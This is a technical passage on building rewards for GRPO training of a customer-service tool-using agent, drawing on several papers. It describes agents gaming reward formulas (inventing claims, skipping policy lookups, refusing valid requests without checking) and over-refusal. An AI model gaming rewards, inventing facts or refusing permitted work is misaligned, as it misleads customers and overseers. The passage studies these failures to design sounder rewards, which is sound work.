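Training requires a numerical reward for each rollout, but the shop's policy is a page of rules written for people. To turn the rules into a reward, the shop must decide what evidence shows that the agent followed each one, who or what will check it, and how heavily to penalize a breach compared with an unhelpful answer.

| Rule in the shop's policy | Evidence | Source of the score |
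|---|---|---|
| Refunds end 30 days after delivery | The delivery date and the payment record | Code |
| Never tell a gift's recipient what it cost | The answer and the order record | A judge, or code that searches the answer for the price |
| When declining a refund, give the reason | The answer and the rule that the agent read | A judge with written criteria |
| Be considerate to customers who have had bad luck | Pairs of answers that staff have compared | A reward model |

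Checking the first rule only requires comparing two dates. The last is much harder to check, because staff can recognise a considerate answer more easily than they can define one.

### Partial credit from code

The simplest reward is 1 if the database ends in the right state and 0 if it doesn't. But if every attempt at a difficult request scores 0, GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce, so designers often give partial credit for getting some of the tool calls right.

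*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring rule of this kind. Its code compares the model's calls with a reference answer and gives a score of zero if the number of calls is wrong or if one call duplicates another. Otherwise, the code finds the best match with the same tool name for each reference call, calculates the share of arguments that agree, and averages these shares.

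Suppose the reference is `issue_refund(order_number="4417", amount=38.00)`. A call that refunds 3.80 on the same order scores 0.5, and so does one that refunds 38.00 on order 4400, even though the money would go to a different customer. Li and colleagues use these scores only to rank examples for training a reward model, where a rough ordering may be enough. In the shop's own reward, a call with the wrong order number should get no credit.

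### Written criteria for a judge

A judge can score a rollout against a rubric, a list of written pass-or-fail criteria. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) set the reward to the share of essential criteria passed, so an agent that passes three of five receives 0.6. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,000 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. On a separate test of multi-step tool use, the share of tasks that reached a 75% pass mark rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Their employer, Scale, was promoting the dataset they trained on.

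Their sample task, about billing tickets at a support desk, shows how such rewards may leave false statements unpenalized. The agent retrieved the right set of tickets but then examined the wrong one, looked up the share price of an unrelated company, and reported that billing tickets had fallen by 100%, when there were 15 in the later period. The article prints seven of the task's 47 criteria. All seven require an action or a finding, and none deducts marks for a false statement. The agent passed two of the seven, both for retrieving the tickets with a suitable tool.

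If the shop scored only required steps, an agent could complete them all, add an invented delivery date, and still receive full marks. If "makes no unsupported statement" were one criterion among ten, violating it would lower the agent's score by only a tenth, and the same would be true of a forbidden refund. The reward therefore needs a separate penalty for breaking prohibitions, applied outside the average.

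### Learning a score from pairs

Suppose a customer asks for a refund after the deadline and explains that she spent a month in hospital. The agent could reply that refunds end 30 days after delivery and that her kettle arrived 41 days ago. Or it could give the same reason, say that the shop is sorry to hear about her illness, and offer to pass her request to a colleague who can consider an exception. Neither reply breaks a rule or invents anything, so the code scores them equally, but the shop's staff prefer the second.

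A reward model learns from such choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores of two responses into the probability that people prefer one of them:

P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) ÷ (e^r(B) + e^r(A)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If the model scores the curt answer (A) 0.2 and the considerate one (B) 1.0, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability P that staff prefer B is 69%. Training minimises −ln P, which is 0.37 here. If the scores were swapped, P would be 31% and the loss 1.17, so training would change the model's parameters to raise B's score relative to A's. After training on thousands of pairs, the model can score answers that no one has labelled.

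The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both would leave the probability at 69%, so a score of 1.0 doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that keeps scores centred near zero, but this doesn't create a pass mark either. If the shop's staff compared two answers that both granted a late refund, they would still pick one, and the model could learn that a warm tone matters more than the deadline. The shop therefore also needs pairs in which staff prefer a plain answer that follows the policy to a warm one that breaks it.

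Preference labels are most useful where a company can't write down its rule completely. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes an assistant for financial advisers. An adviser asked whether a client had made any large recent withdrawals. The assistant correctly reported one of $500,000, then added that the client might be losing confidence in the market and that the adviser should monitor her emotional state. The automated compliance check passed the answer because it didn't promise returns or recommend shares. But the client's records didn't support the comment about her confidence, and the advice to monitor her emotions was improper.

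To teach the assistant to avoid such remarks, two compliance officers compared answers to 2,500 sensitive queries and a third settled disagreements, which produced 2,038 preference pairs. The first two officers agreed 84% of the time, so even experts found many cases unclear. Liu used the pairs for DPO after GRPO and did not train a reward model on them. At first the assistant refused unnecessarily in 8% of cases. This fell to 1.5% after Liu added about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to an overcautious one, and strengthened the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point.

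### How well reward models score tool calls

Agarwal and colleagues at IBM built FC-RewardBench to test whether a reward model scores a correct tool call higher than an incorrect one. Its 1,500 pairs come from the single-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, and the incorrect calls are real mistakes from 25 models. Random guessing would pick the correct call half the time.

| Fault in the incorrect call | Pairs |
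|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | 650 |
| Wrong function name | 403 |
| Wrong number of calls | 245 |
| Missing optional argument | 78 |
| Missing required argument | 45 |
| Wrong data type | 43 |
| Unexpected argument | 21 |
| Wrong output format | 15 |

Code could find the 124 faults in the last four rows, about 8% of the total, without an answer key, plus any function names that aren't on the tool list. Most of the other faults are calls that a harness would accept, such as one that sets the number of players in a game to 5 when the user asked for 6.

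Agarwal and colleagues tested eight general-purpose reward models that score well on ordinary text, and most did poorly on tool calls. All six large language models used as judges exceeded 80% accuracy. IBM's own reward models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, did better than any of these judges at a much lower cost per judgment. A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark predicted how useful it was for choosing the best of 32 candidate calls, with an average correlation of 0.84.

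These results are less encouraging for longer conversations. When the 14-billion-parameter reward model chose among the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter agent specialised in tool use, the agent's multi-turn accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.6%. For a general model of the same size, accuracy rose from 26.4% to 31.5%. The experiments use the reward model only to select outputs and filter training data. GRPO is a harder test of the reward model because it keeps moving the agent towards whatever scores highly, including kinds of output that the benchmark doesn't contain.

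In each of IBM's training pairs, one call matched a reference answer and the other didn't. No person chose between them, so the reward model is a learned substitute for an answer key. It can score calls that have no reference answer, but it wasn't trained on what customers or compliance officers prefer.

Li and colleagues, whose reward model is also called ToolRM, ranked their 30,000 pairs with the partial-credit rule described above. They first trained a model to score one response at a time, but it learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data and did badly on unfamiliar tasks. They then trained it to read two responses, criticise both and pick the better one. This raised accuracy by up to 14.28%, and their small models scored higher than Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 on their own benchmark. However, a model that compares pairs is awkward to use as a reward, because comparing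 every pair among eight attempts takes 28 judgments.

Other reward models score each call in a rollout, so that a good lookup can earn credit even if the final answer is wrong. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to score each call 1 or 0 for whether it was necessary and 1 or 0 for whether its arguments were good, then multiplied the two scores to get the call's label. A 3-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict this label from 10,000 labelled rollouts.

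Adding these predictions to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven sets of search questions from 46.9% to 48.6%, with similar gains on mathematics with Python. Ma and colleagues gave the predictions a weight of 0.01, against 1 for the final answer. In a simpler version of the method, the agent learned to avoid low scores by making fewer calls. Both labels were needed because rewarding only good arguments led to too many calls, while rewarding only necessity reduced the number of calls but risked making each one worse.

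These experiments measured correct answers, not invented calls or policy breaches. At the shop, the necessity label could even do harm, because a judge that looks only for progress towards the customer's refund may mark a call to `read_policy` as unnecessary. The judge's instructions should count checks required by the policy as progress.

### A reward that multiplies its parts

Liu's reward for the financial assistant adds four scores:

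reward = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance

Format is 1 if the output has the required structure and spells the tool names correctly, and 0 otherwise. Correctness is itself a product:

correctness = name × coverage × accuracy

Name is 0 if the agent calls any tool that doesn't exist, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of required tools that the agent called, and accuracy measures how well the agent's arguments worked in a test copy of the company's systems. Efficiency starts at 1 and falls as the agent takes more steps than the shortest correct rollout. Compliance is −10 if a set of text patterns and a small trained classifier detect a breach, and 0 otherwise.

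The shop could score its kettle requests in the same way. In a correct rollout for a day 20 request, the agent calls `find_order`, `read_policy` and `issue_refund`. For a day 41 request, it makes only the first two calls and declines the refund.

| Rollout | Format | Correctness | Efficiency | Compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20: makes the three correct calls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
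| Day 20: refunds without reading the policy | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Day 20: refuses without making any call | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Day 20: also calls `track_parcel` | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Day 41: pays the refund | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −10 | −7.5 |

The invented tool cancels the credit for the three correct calls. It also makes the rollout fail the format check, and Liu adds that no rollout failing this check can receive positive reinforcement, whatever its other scores. If correctness were an average instead of a product, the rollout would keep two-thirds of its correctness score.

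The table also shows that a formula can easily reward the wrong behavior. The table caps efficiency at 1, the top of the range Liu states, although the printed formula sets only a minimum. Without the cap, skipping `read_policy` would raise efficiency to 1.33, and the careless refund would tie with the correct one at 3. Even with the cap, refusing a valid request without looking anything up earns two-thirds of full marks. Some requests need no tool, and for these coverage and efficiency would both divide by zero, so the shop would have to define those two scores separately.

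Liu compared the multiplied and added versions of correctness on 500 internal queries, before the DPO stage. With multiplication, the tool error rate was 15% and the agent completed 88% of tasks, compared with 22% and 80% with addition. GRPO with a plain success-or-failure reward gave 21% and 82%, so more detailed scoring beat the plain reward only when a wrong tool name could cancel the other scores. If each query counts once, the seven-point gap in error rates between multiplication and addition has a margin of about five points either way, which doesn't account for differences between training runs. Liu is the sole author and can't release the test set, so nobody else can check the result.

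A compliance penalty of 5 was too small, and 20 worked no better than 10. It is surprising that 5 wasn't enough, because a rollout that broke policy but was otherwise perfect would already score −2, below every compliant rollout. The paper doesn't explain why 10 worked better. Removing the penalty raised the violation rate but left tool errors at 15%, which supports scoring violations and tool errors separately.

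The reward also depended on the test copy of the company's systems. When someone renamed a field in one of the live systems, every accuracy score fell to zero for two days. The shop should record each part of its reward separately during training, so it notices a fault like this before the agent learns from it.

### When the human reference is unreliable

Liu's correctness score needs a list of the tool calls each request requires. Scoring the text of an answer similarly needs a list of the facts a good answer should contain. Companies can take these facts from their own staff's replies, but about a quarter of the claims Stoianov and colleagues checked in such replies were not fully supported by the agent's sources.

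A language-model agent split 2,760 replies into separate claims and looked for evidence for each. It resolved every claim and question in only 54.8% of the replies. About half of the roughly 2,190 unsupported claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. The rest concerned either general rules that the documents didn't contain or procedures, such as whether staff could reconsider a decision.

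The checker was deliberately over-sensitive. In 100 examples reviewed by hand, 66% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 90% of the real ones. If those rates apply to the full set, the true share of unsupported claims is closer to 18% than 25%. Few of these claims were operators' mistakes, which appeared in at most about 5% of the examples reviewed by hand.

Stoianov and colleagues first had a model rewrite the replies without the unsupported claims, to make them suitable for imitation. The agent trained on the rewritten replies addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of test conversations, compared with 80.4% for an agent that imitated a stronger model. Removing the claims probably left many replies accurate but incomplete. For example, if a shop employee writes that a parcel is in Leeds and will arrive tomorrow, deleting both facts leaves nothing that helps the customer.

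For GRPO, they instead used the verified claims as a checklist. An answer earned credit for including them, in any wording, and wasn't penalized for omitting what the agent couldn't know. Unsupported claims were still useful, since many pointed to a missing document or tool. One led an editor to add the rule that a customer's status updates within 96 hours.

### Precision, coverage and rules

The tools of this agent only retrieve information, so its reward concerns what it tells customers. The final version is:

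reward = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × rule factor × length factor

Precision, p, measures how well evidence retrieved in the same rollout supports the agent's claims. Coverage, c, measures how much of the verified checklist the answer includes, and falls if the answer misses what the customer wanted. The third quantity, q, is the share of the necessary knowledge-base sections that the agent retrieved. The rule factor is 1 for an answer with no violations and can fall to 0.4. The length factor reduces the reward for very long or malformed rollouts. GPT-5.5 scores precision and coverage by comparing all the attempts at one request.

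Suppose a customer asks when her refund will arrive. The checklist has two verified facts: the shop sent the money on 2 October, and card refunds take up to five working days. If precision and coverage are simple fractions, and the agent always reads the necessary section, some possible answers score as follows.

| Answer | p | c | Rule factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both facts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
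| Gives only the date of payment | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Gives both facts and invents an arrival day | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gives both facts but makes a forbidden disclosure | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Is accurate but includes neither fact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Inventing the arrival day rightly lowers the reward more than leaving out a fact. But the answer with the forbidden disclosure still scores higher than the accurate answer that includes neither fact. With Liu's deduction of 10, the answer with the disclosure would rank last. A factor that only shrinks the reward lets helpfulness compensate for a breach. That may be tolerable for a clumsy explanation, but not for granting a late refund or disclosing a stranger's address.

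Stoianov and colleagues reached this formula after training agents with several simpler ones. The table compares the agents on the same 500 test conversations, and its last column gives flagged answers as a share of all conversations.

| Reward | Text answers flagged | Customer's need addressed | Conversations with a text answer | Conversations with a flagged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% | 50% |
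| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% | 19% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% | 62% |
| F1 of precision and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% | 26% |
| F1 and retrieval bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% | 19% |
| F1, retrieval bonus and rulebook gate | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% | 14% |
| New core, retrieval bonus and rulebook gate | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% | 10% |
| New core, retrieval bonus and weighted checks | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% | 7% |
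| Final reward, with length and format penalties | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% | 8% |

An agent rewarded only for precision can score well by saying very little. The agent trained with this reward answered in text less often than those trained with coverage or F1, and it addressed the customer's need in only 61.8% of conversations.

Rewarding coverage alone made the agent worse than no training. It learned to reproduce the facts operators give, but the reward did not discourage it from adding other claims. Giving credit for all operator claims, including unverified ones, raised the flag rate further, from 76.7% to 82.4%. A company that rewards its agent for resembling good human answers, without checking what else the agent says, can expect a similar result.

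F1, 2pc ÷ (p + c), is a standard way to combine precision (p) and coverage (c). It is low if either is low, so it gives little reward for precision when coverage is poor. With coverage at 0.2, an answer with perfect precision scores 0.33, and one whose claims are half unsupported scores 0.29. The new core, p × (0.3 + 0.7c), gives 0.44 and 0.22. Replacing F1 with this core lowered the flag rate from 17.2% to 12.3%.

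### Why the agent stopped looking things up

In early runs with F1, the agent nearly stopped consulting the knowledge base. It could often write a plausible answer from memorised patterns, and the reward didn't directly credit finding the evidence first. Stoianov and colleagues therefore added the bonus 0.2pq. Because the bonus is multiplied by precision, an agent can't earn all of it by reading the right section and then inventing an answer. They also balanced the training set, with 2,135 conversations that required a lookup and 2,135 that didn't, so that searching would not always be rewarded.

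With a bonus of 0.2pq, the flag rate fell from 32.5% to 26.7%, but doubling the bonus to 0.4pq raised it to 30.7%. Stoianov and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the reward was capped at 1. If precision and coverage are equal and the agent has read everything it should, the reward reaches the cap when both are 0.83 with the smaller bonus, but 0.71 with the larger one. With the larger bonus, an answer can therefore receive the maximum reward even if more than a quarter of its claims are unsupported, and improving it further would not raise the reward.

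The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, because a four-point gap could easily arise by chance with about 350 answers from each agent. The final formula still has the same weakness. If an answer covers the whole checklist but one claim in six is unsupported, the core gives 0.83 and the bonus 0.17, so the answer gets the full score of 1. The shop could avoid this by dividing the sum by 1.2 instead of capping it at 1.

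### Putting the rules into the reward

A true statement can break a rule, so precision doesn't prevent forbidden disclosures. Stoianov and colleagues gave a judge the rules already in the agent's instructions and had it rate how well each answer followed them. They then multiplied the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g is that rating. This rulebook gate lowered the flag rate from 26.7% to 17.2%. The agent also answered more often, perhaps because the judge did not favour refusals and gave full credit to any answer that broke no rule.

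One overall compliance score still missed recurring faults. Quality assessors reviewed 674 of the agent's answers, and their comments led to 14 yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent had looked up the customer's records and whether it had explained a delayed payment properly. Ten checks met the requirement to flag more than 5% of the agent's answers and clearly fewer of the operators' replies. Each violation added between 0.1 and 0.5 to a total that lowered the rule factor, and violations involving mandatory rules or private information added the most.

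Replacing the gate with these checks and a separate penalty for missing the customer's need lowered the flag rate from 12.3% to 8.1%. The share of conversations in which the agent addressed that need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, still well below the untrained model's 89.0%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the individual checks, since all changed at once. The researchers also chose among the designs on the same 500 conversations, which may make the later designs look better than they are.

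The shop shouldn't copy the 5% filter for serious breaches. If the agent pays a forbidden refund in 2% of conversations, the filter would discard the check that detects it. Frequency is a good reason to check for an annoying habit, but costly or illegal acts need a check however rare they are.

Neither this reward nor Liu's contains a reward model trained on human preferences. Stoianov and colleagues considered preference labels for helpfulness too costly and noisy, so they tried a judge of operators' style instead. That version raised the flag rate and later did worse with live customers.

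### Scoring a refusal

A reward must distinguish between an agent that can't help and one that could but doesn't. Stoianov and colleagues gave no reward for most hand-overs. A hand-over could earn credit if the customer's latest message appeared to ask for a person, or if the request needed no documents and none of the attempts had looked up customer data. Even then, it earned less if another attempt at the same request had produced a better text answer. If a request was unanswerable and the agent honestly said it couldn't answer, the response counted as at least half coverage.

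These rules discourage the agent from passing every customer to staff, but they could also teach it to answer when it should hand the customer over. A customer with a dispute that only a person can settle may not use any phrase that matches the pattern for requesting a person. The shop can avoid relying on such patterns by labelling each training request with the right outcome.

| Request | Full score | Low score | Penalty |
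|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking kettle, day 20 | Pays the refund and reports it accurately | Declines or hands over | Announces a refund it never paid |
| Leaking kettle, day 41 | Declines and gives the reason | Hands over without a reason | Pays the refund |
| Refund with no order number | Asks for the number | Hands over at once | Guesses a number |
| "Where is my parcel?" | Says it can't track parcels and hands over | Declines and offers nothing | Invents a location |
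| Customer asks for a person | Hands over | Asks unnecessary questions first | Claims to have handed over but hasn't |

The size of the penalty determines how cautious the agent becomes. If it is uncertain whether an action is allowed, attempting the action has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when:

chance of success > (score for abstaining − score for failing) ÷ (score for succeeding − score for failing)

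If success scores 1, abstaining 0 and a breach −1, the agent should act when its chance of success is above 50%. If a breach scores −9 instead, the threshold rises to 90%. Liu's formula also has a 90% threshold, since a perfect rollout scores 3, a refusal without any calls scores 2, and a rollout that is perfect except for a breach scores −7. That threshold suits payments, but it would produce many needless refusals on ordinary questions. The agent can also reduce its uncertainty by checking the delivery date, so the reward should allow an extra lookup.

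### Writing the shop's reward

The shop should begin by splitting its policy into single rules and writing, for each rule, one example that follows it and one that breaks it. If two managers disagree about an example, they need to clarify the rule before a judge applies it. Code should check whatever can be decided from dates, amounts and identifiers, and a judge can check the rest.

The shop should next collect requests that call for different outcomes, including similar cases such as refunds requested on days 30 and 31, or questions about a parcel with and without a tracking tool. If refusal is right for most of these requests, the agent can earn a good average reward by refusing everything, and if it is right for almost none, the agent has little opportunity to learn when to refuse. Where the shop uses staff replies as a reference, it should remove any claim that the agent couldn't have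 verified.

The shop can then combine the scores in a simple way, giving −9 for a forbidden payment or disclosure and −1 for an invented call or claim. For every other rollout, it multiplies the outcome score by precision and by a factor for minor rule violations. Multiplying means that politeness can't make up for a wrong order number, and the fixed penalties make serious breaches score lower than any refusal.

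Before training, the shop should write several rollouts for each request by hand, have staff rank them, and calculate their rewards. The set should include attempts to exploit the formula, such as an answer with no facts, a refusal without a lookup, a search whose result the agent ignores, and an otherwise perfect answer with one invented sentence. If any of these scores higher than a rollout that staff consider better, the formula needs to change. This check takes an afternoon and would have revealed the missing cap on efficiency.

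Some rollouts will still tie, like the two answers to the customer who had been in hospital. A reward model trained on staff preferences could help break these ties. The shop should limit that model's contribution to the reward to a small range, say 0 to 0.1, so that it can rank acceptable answers but can't raise an answer that breaks policy above one that follows it.

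## How GRPO learns from the reward

GRPO uses the rewards for a group of rollouts to update the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a model on mathematics problems, as a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second large model to predict the reward, then makes rollouts that score above the prediction more likely. GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of the prediction, so it doesn't need the second model. According to Liu, this halves the GPU memory needed.

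### One update, step by step

Each round of training goes through the same steps for every request:

1. The model makes a group of attempts, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The scorer gives each rollout a reward, r.
3. The training software converts each reward into an advantage, A, which measures how far the rollout is above or below its group: A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
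4. The software assigns this advantage to every token, or short piece of text, that the model wrote in the rollout. Ma and colleagues leave out the tool results, because the model didn't write them.
5. The software adjusts the model so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The updated model then makes the next attempts.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 attempts. Agent training usually uses smaller groups, because each attempt is a whole conversation with tool calls. Liu tried groups of 4, 8 and 16 and chose 8, since 4 gave unstable advantages and 16 took more compute for little benefit.

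The adjustment in the last step maximises the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. If a token's probability was 0.50 and the rollout earned a positive advantage, ρ reaches 1.2 when the probability reaches 0.60, and raising the probability further doesn't improve the objective. If the advantage was negative, lowering the probability below 0.40 doesn't improve it either. ρ starts again at 1 when the updated model generates new rollouts, so clipping slows the model's change without limiting the total change over training.

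The last term limits how far. D compares the model with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before GRPO began:

D = P_ref ÷ P_now − ln(P_ref ÷ P_now) − 1

If both models give a token the same probability, D is 0. If the reference model gives it 0.2 and the trained model 0.8, D is 0.64. β controls how strongly training penalizes this drift, and *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04.

Some teams drop the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the penalty is needed mainly with a learned reward model, whose scores are reliable only for outputs like those it was trained on. A rule that checks the final answer to a sum stays accurate however much training changes the model being trained. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools for mathematics, omits the penalty and scores answers by rule. The kitchenware shop should keep the penalty, because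 a judge supplies part of its reward and the judge may score new kinds of answer wrongly.

Liu's formula divides by the reference model's probability instead of the sampling model's, and it uses one ratio for the whole rollout instead of one per token. Taken literally, this would almost stop the training. If each of 200 tokens became just 0.1% more likely than under the reference model, the rollout's ratio would exceed 1.2. Liu's agent changed far more than that over about 8,000 steps, and Liu used a standard open-source library, so the formula is probably a notation error.

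### Why a larger penalty may change nothing

Suppose eight rollouts handle a valid refund, and the shop scores them with Liu's reward. Seven are perfect and score 3. The eighth also pays the refund correctly but discloses a stranger's address, so it scores 3 − 10 = −7. The mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 3.31. Each perfect rollout gets an advantage of about +0.38, and the eighth gets about −2.65.

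If the penalty were 20, the breach would score −17. The mean would fall to 0.5, the standard deviation would double to 6.61, and the advantages would still be +0.38 and −2.65. However large the penalty, no advantage in a group of eight can fall below −√7, or about −2.65. This fits Liu's report that doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 brought no further gain. The limit doesn't explain why a penalty of 5 was too small, since 5 gives the same advantages. The difference in results may have come from chance variation between training runs.

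A larger penalty can do harm when the other rollouts vary in quality. Suppose four rollouts score 3, and the rest refuse the valid refund without looking anything up, which earns 2 under Liu's formula. The table shows what happens when a breach replaces one of these refusals.

| Group of eight | Advantage of a 3 | Advantage of a 2 | Advantage of the breach | Gap between a 3 and a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
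| Four 3s, four 2s | +1.00 | −1.00 | none | 2.00 |
| Four 3s, three 2s, breach with penalty 5 | +0.63 | 0.00 | −2.53 | 0.63 |
| Four 3s, three 2s, breach with penalty 10 | +0.51 | +0.20 | −2.62 | 0.31 |
| Four 3s, three 2s, breach with penalty 20 | +0.44 | +0.29 | −2.64 | 0.15 |

With a penalty of 10, the lazy refusals have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely. The breach gets nearly the same advantage at every penalty. The larger penalty mostly shrinks the difference in advantage between good and mediocre service.

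### Failures that rarely appear in a group

When all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is harmless if all eight are perfect, but if all eight pay a forbidden refund, the error goes uncorrected.

Such groups are common. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, the probability that all G rollouts in a group succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no learning signal.

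Rare breaches are harder to learn from because few groups contain one. If the agent breaks a rule in 1% of rollouts, the chance that a group of eight contains a breach is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The agent may still learn to be more helpful from the other groups, but it learns nothing about the breach from them. If the agent breaks the rule in only 0.1% of rollouts, the chance falls to 0.8%. At the 1% rate, groups of 64 would raise the chance to 47%, but they need eight times as many rollouts, and the number of breaches per thousand rollouts stays the same.

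GRPO also has fewer breaches to learn from as training reduces them. Liu's compliance penalty applied to fewer than 3% of rollouts after the first 1,000 steps. If those breaches were spread evenly over the requests, fewer than 22% of groups contained one, so most of the later training had little to do with compliance.

The shop can start by writing harder requests. Bay and Yearick prove that when rewards take only two values, the strength of a group's update is proportional to √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, where G is the number of rollouts in the group and k is the number that succeed. This expression equals 0.33 if one rollout in eight fails and 0.50 if four do. Averaged over many groups of eight, the update is about 15 times as strong when the agent breaks the rule on 25% of rollouts as when it breaks the rule on 1%. Harder requests might come on day 31, or from a customer who pleads illness. In one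 airline task used by Modecrua and colleagues, a customer asking to cancel reservations keeps telling the agent how lenient it is.

The shop can also oversample requests that have already caused trouble, meaning it trains on them more often. Liu's system collected 200 to 300 candidates a week by flagging failed tool calls, long rollouts, compliance alerts, and advisers who asked again within 30 seconds. Verified failures went into the GRPO requests and the SFT examples every two or three weeks. Liu credits this with raising task completion from 88% to 91% over three months, but the paper's internal test shows the same rise from adding DPO, so it is unclear how much the extra requests contributed.

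DAPO, a variant of GRPO, oversamples automatically by discarding groups with identical scores and drawing new ones. This won't find rare breaches for the shop, because the filter also keeps groups whose answers differ only in completeness. The shop would have to keep sampling until a breach appeared. If 1% of conversations contain a breach, that takes about 13 groups, or 104 conversations, for each group that contains one. Preference pairs avoid this search because someone can write the bad answer or take it from a log.

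Whichever method the shop uses, its training requests will no longer resemble ordinary traffic, so it should measure the breach rate on a separate sample of ordinary requests.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right", where the advantage is just the reward minus the group mean. In the group with seven 3s and a −7, the advantages become +1.25 and −8.75, and a larger penalty increases the magnitude of both. The advantage of a 3 is always one point higher than that of a 2 in the same group, whether or not the group contains a breach.

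This matters for the shop, which scores a forbidden refund at −9, a success at 1 and abstaining at 0 so that the agent pays only when it is more than 90% sure. Suppose allowed and forbidden requests look alike to the agent, and it pays in half of its attempts at each.

| Group of eight | Advantage of paying, standard GRPO | Advantage of paying, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Refund allowed: four 1s, four 0s | +1 | +0.5 |
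| Refund forbidden: four −9s, four 0s | −1 | −4.5 |

Under standard GRPO, the two kinds of group produce equally large updates in opposite directions. The agent therefore learns to pay whenever more than half of such requests are allowed, and the choice of −9 has no effect. Dr. GRPO restores the 90% threshold, but one extreme score can now cause a very large update, so the shop should choose the penalty carefully and watch for instability.

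*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, makes the usual argument for Dr. GRPO, which is that dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages in groups split seven to one, so nearly settled requests count for more than contested ones. The lone rollout's advantage is indeed large, but by Bay and Yearick's formula, the group as a whole still has less effect than an evenly split one, 0.33 against 0.50. Without the division, the figures are 0.11 and 0.25, so the division only narrows the relative difference.

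The division also has a benefit. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that a real 8-billion-parameter language model, trained to express its uncertainty accurately, scored 0.06 higher on average without the division. Neither result concerns tool calls or company rules.

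Dr. GRPO also stops averaging over the tokens of each rollout. With that averaging, which standard GRPO uses, an advantage of −2.65 amounts to about −0.027 per token in a 100-token answer but only −0.007 in a 400-token one, so long bad answers are penalized less per token than short ones. When *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared the two methods on mathematics, GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

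### Which call deserves the credit

A rollout's advantage applies to all of its calls. If the agent finds the right order, reads the rule and then pays a forbidden refund, training penalises the lookup along with the payment. The penalty on the lookup cancels out if all eight rollouts begin with the same lookup, because it receives +0.38 seven times and −2.65 once, which add up to zero. Only the calls that differ between good and bad rollouts have a net effect. But with eight rollouts, a harmless difference can coincide with the forbidden refund by chance, and a 40-turn conversation has many such differences.

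Modecrua and colleagues tried to assign credit more precisely by scoring every turn. They trained agents on τ-bench's airline tasks with groups of four rollouts. In their first design, a call that exactly matched the answer key scored 1, a partial match 0.5 to 0.99, a lookup 0.3, and any other change to the database 0.1. Errors and duplicate calls received small penalties. They normalised each turn's scores across the group, summed the normalised scores from the current turn onwards, and added the normalised final outcome.

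The table shows the results for their 30-billion-parameter agent, on 50 airline tasks with four attempts at each.

| Training | Steps | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 480 | 54.0% |
| Turn-level version, outcome reward only | 60 | 68.0% |
| Turn-level version, first set of turn scores | 187 | 54.0% |
| The same scores, with a revised advantage formula | 251 | 56.5% |
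| Calibrated turn scores | not given | 69.5% |

Training on the plausible turn scores made the agent perform worse than it did without training. Modecrua and colleagues examined 5,952 rollouts and found that lookups were equally common in successes and failures, so rewarding them gave no useful guidance. The negative outcome score also often outweighed the small bonus for a lookup, so training discouraged lookups that the agent needed.

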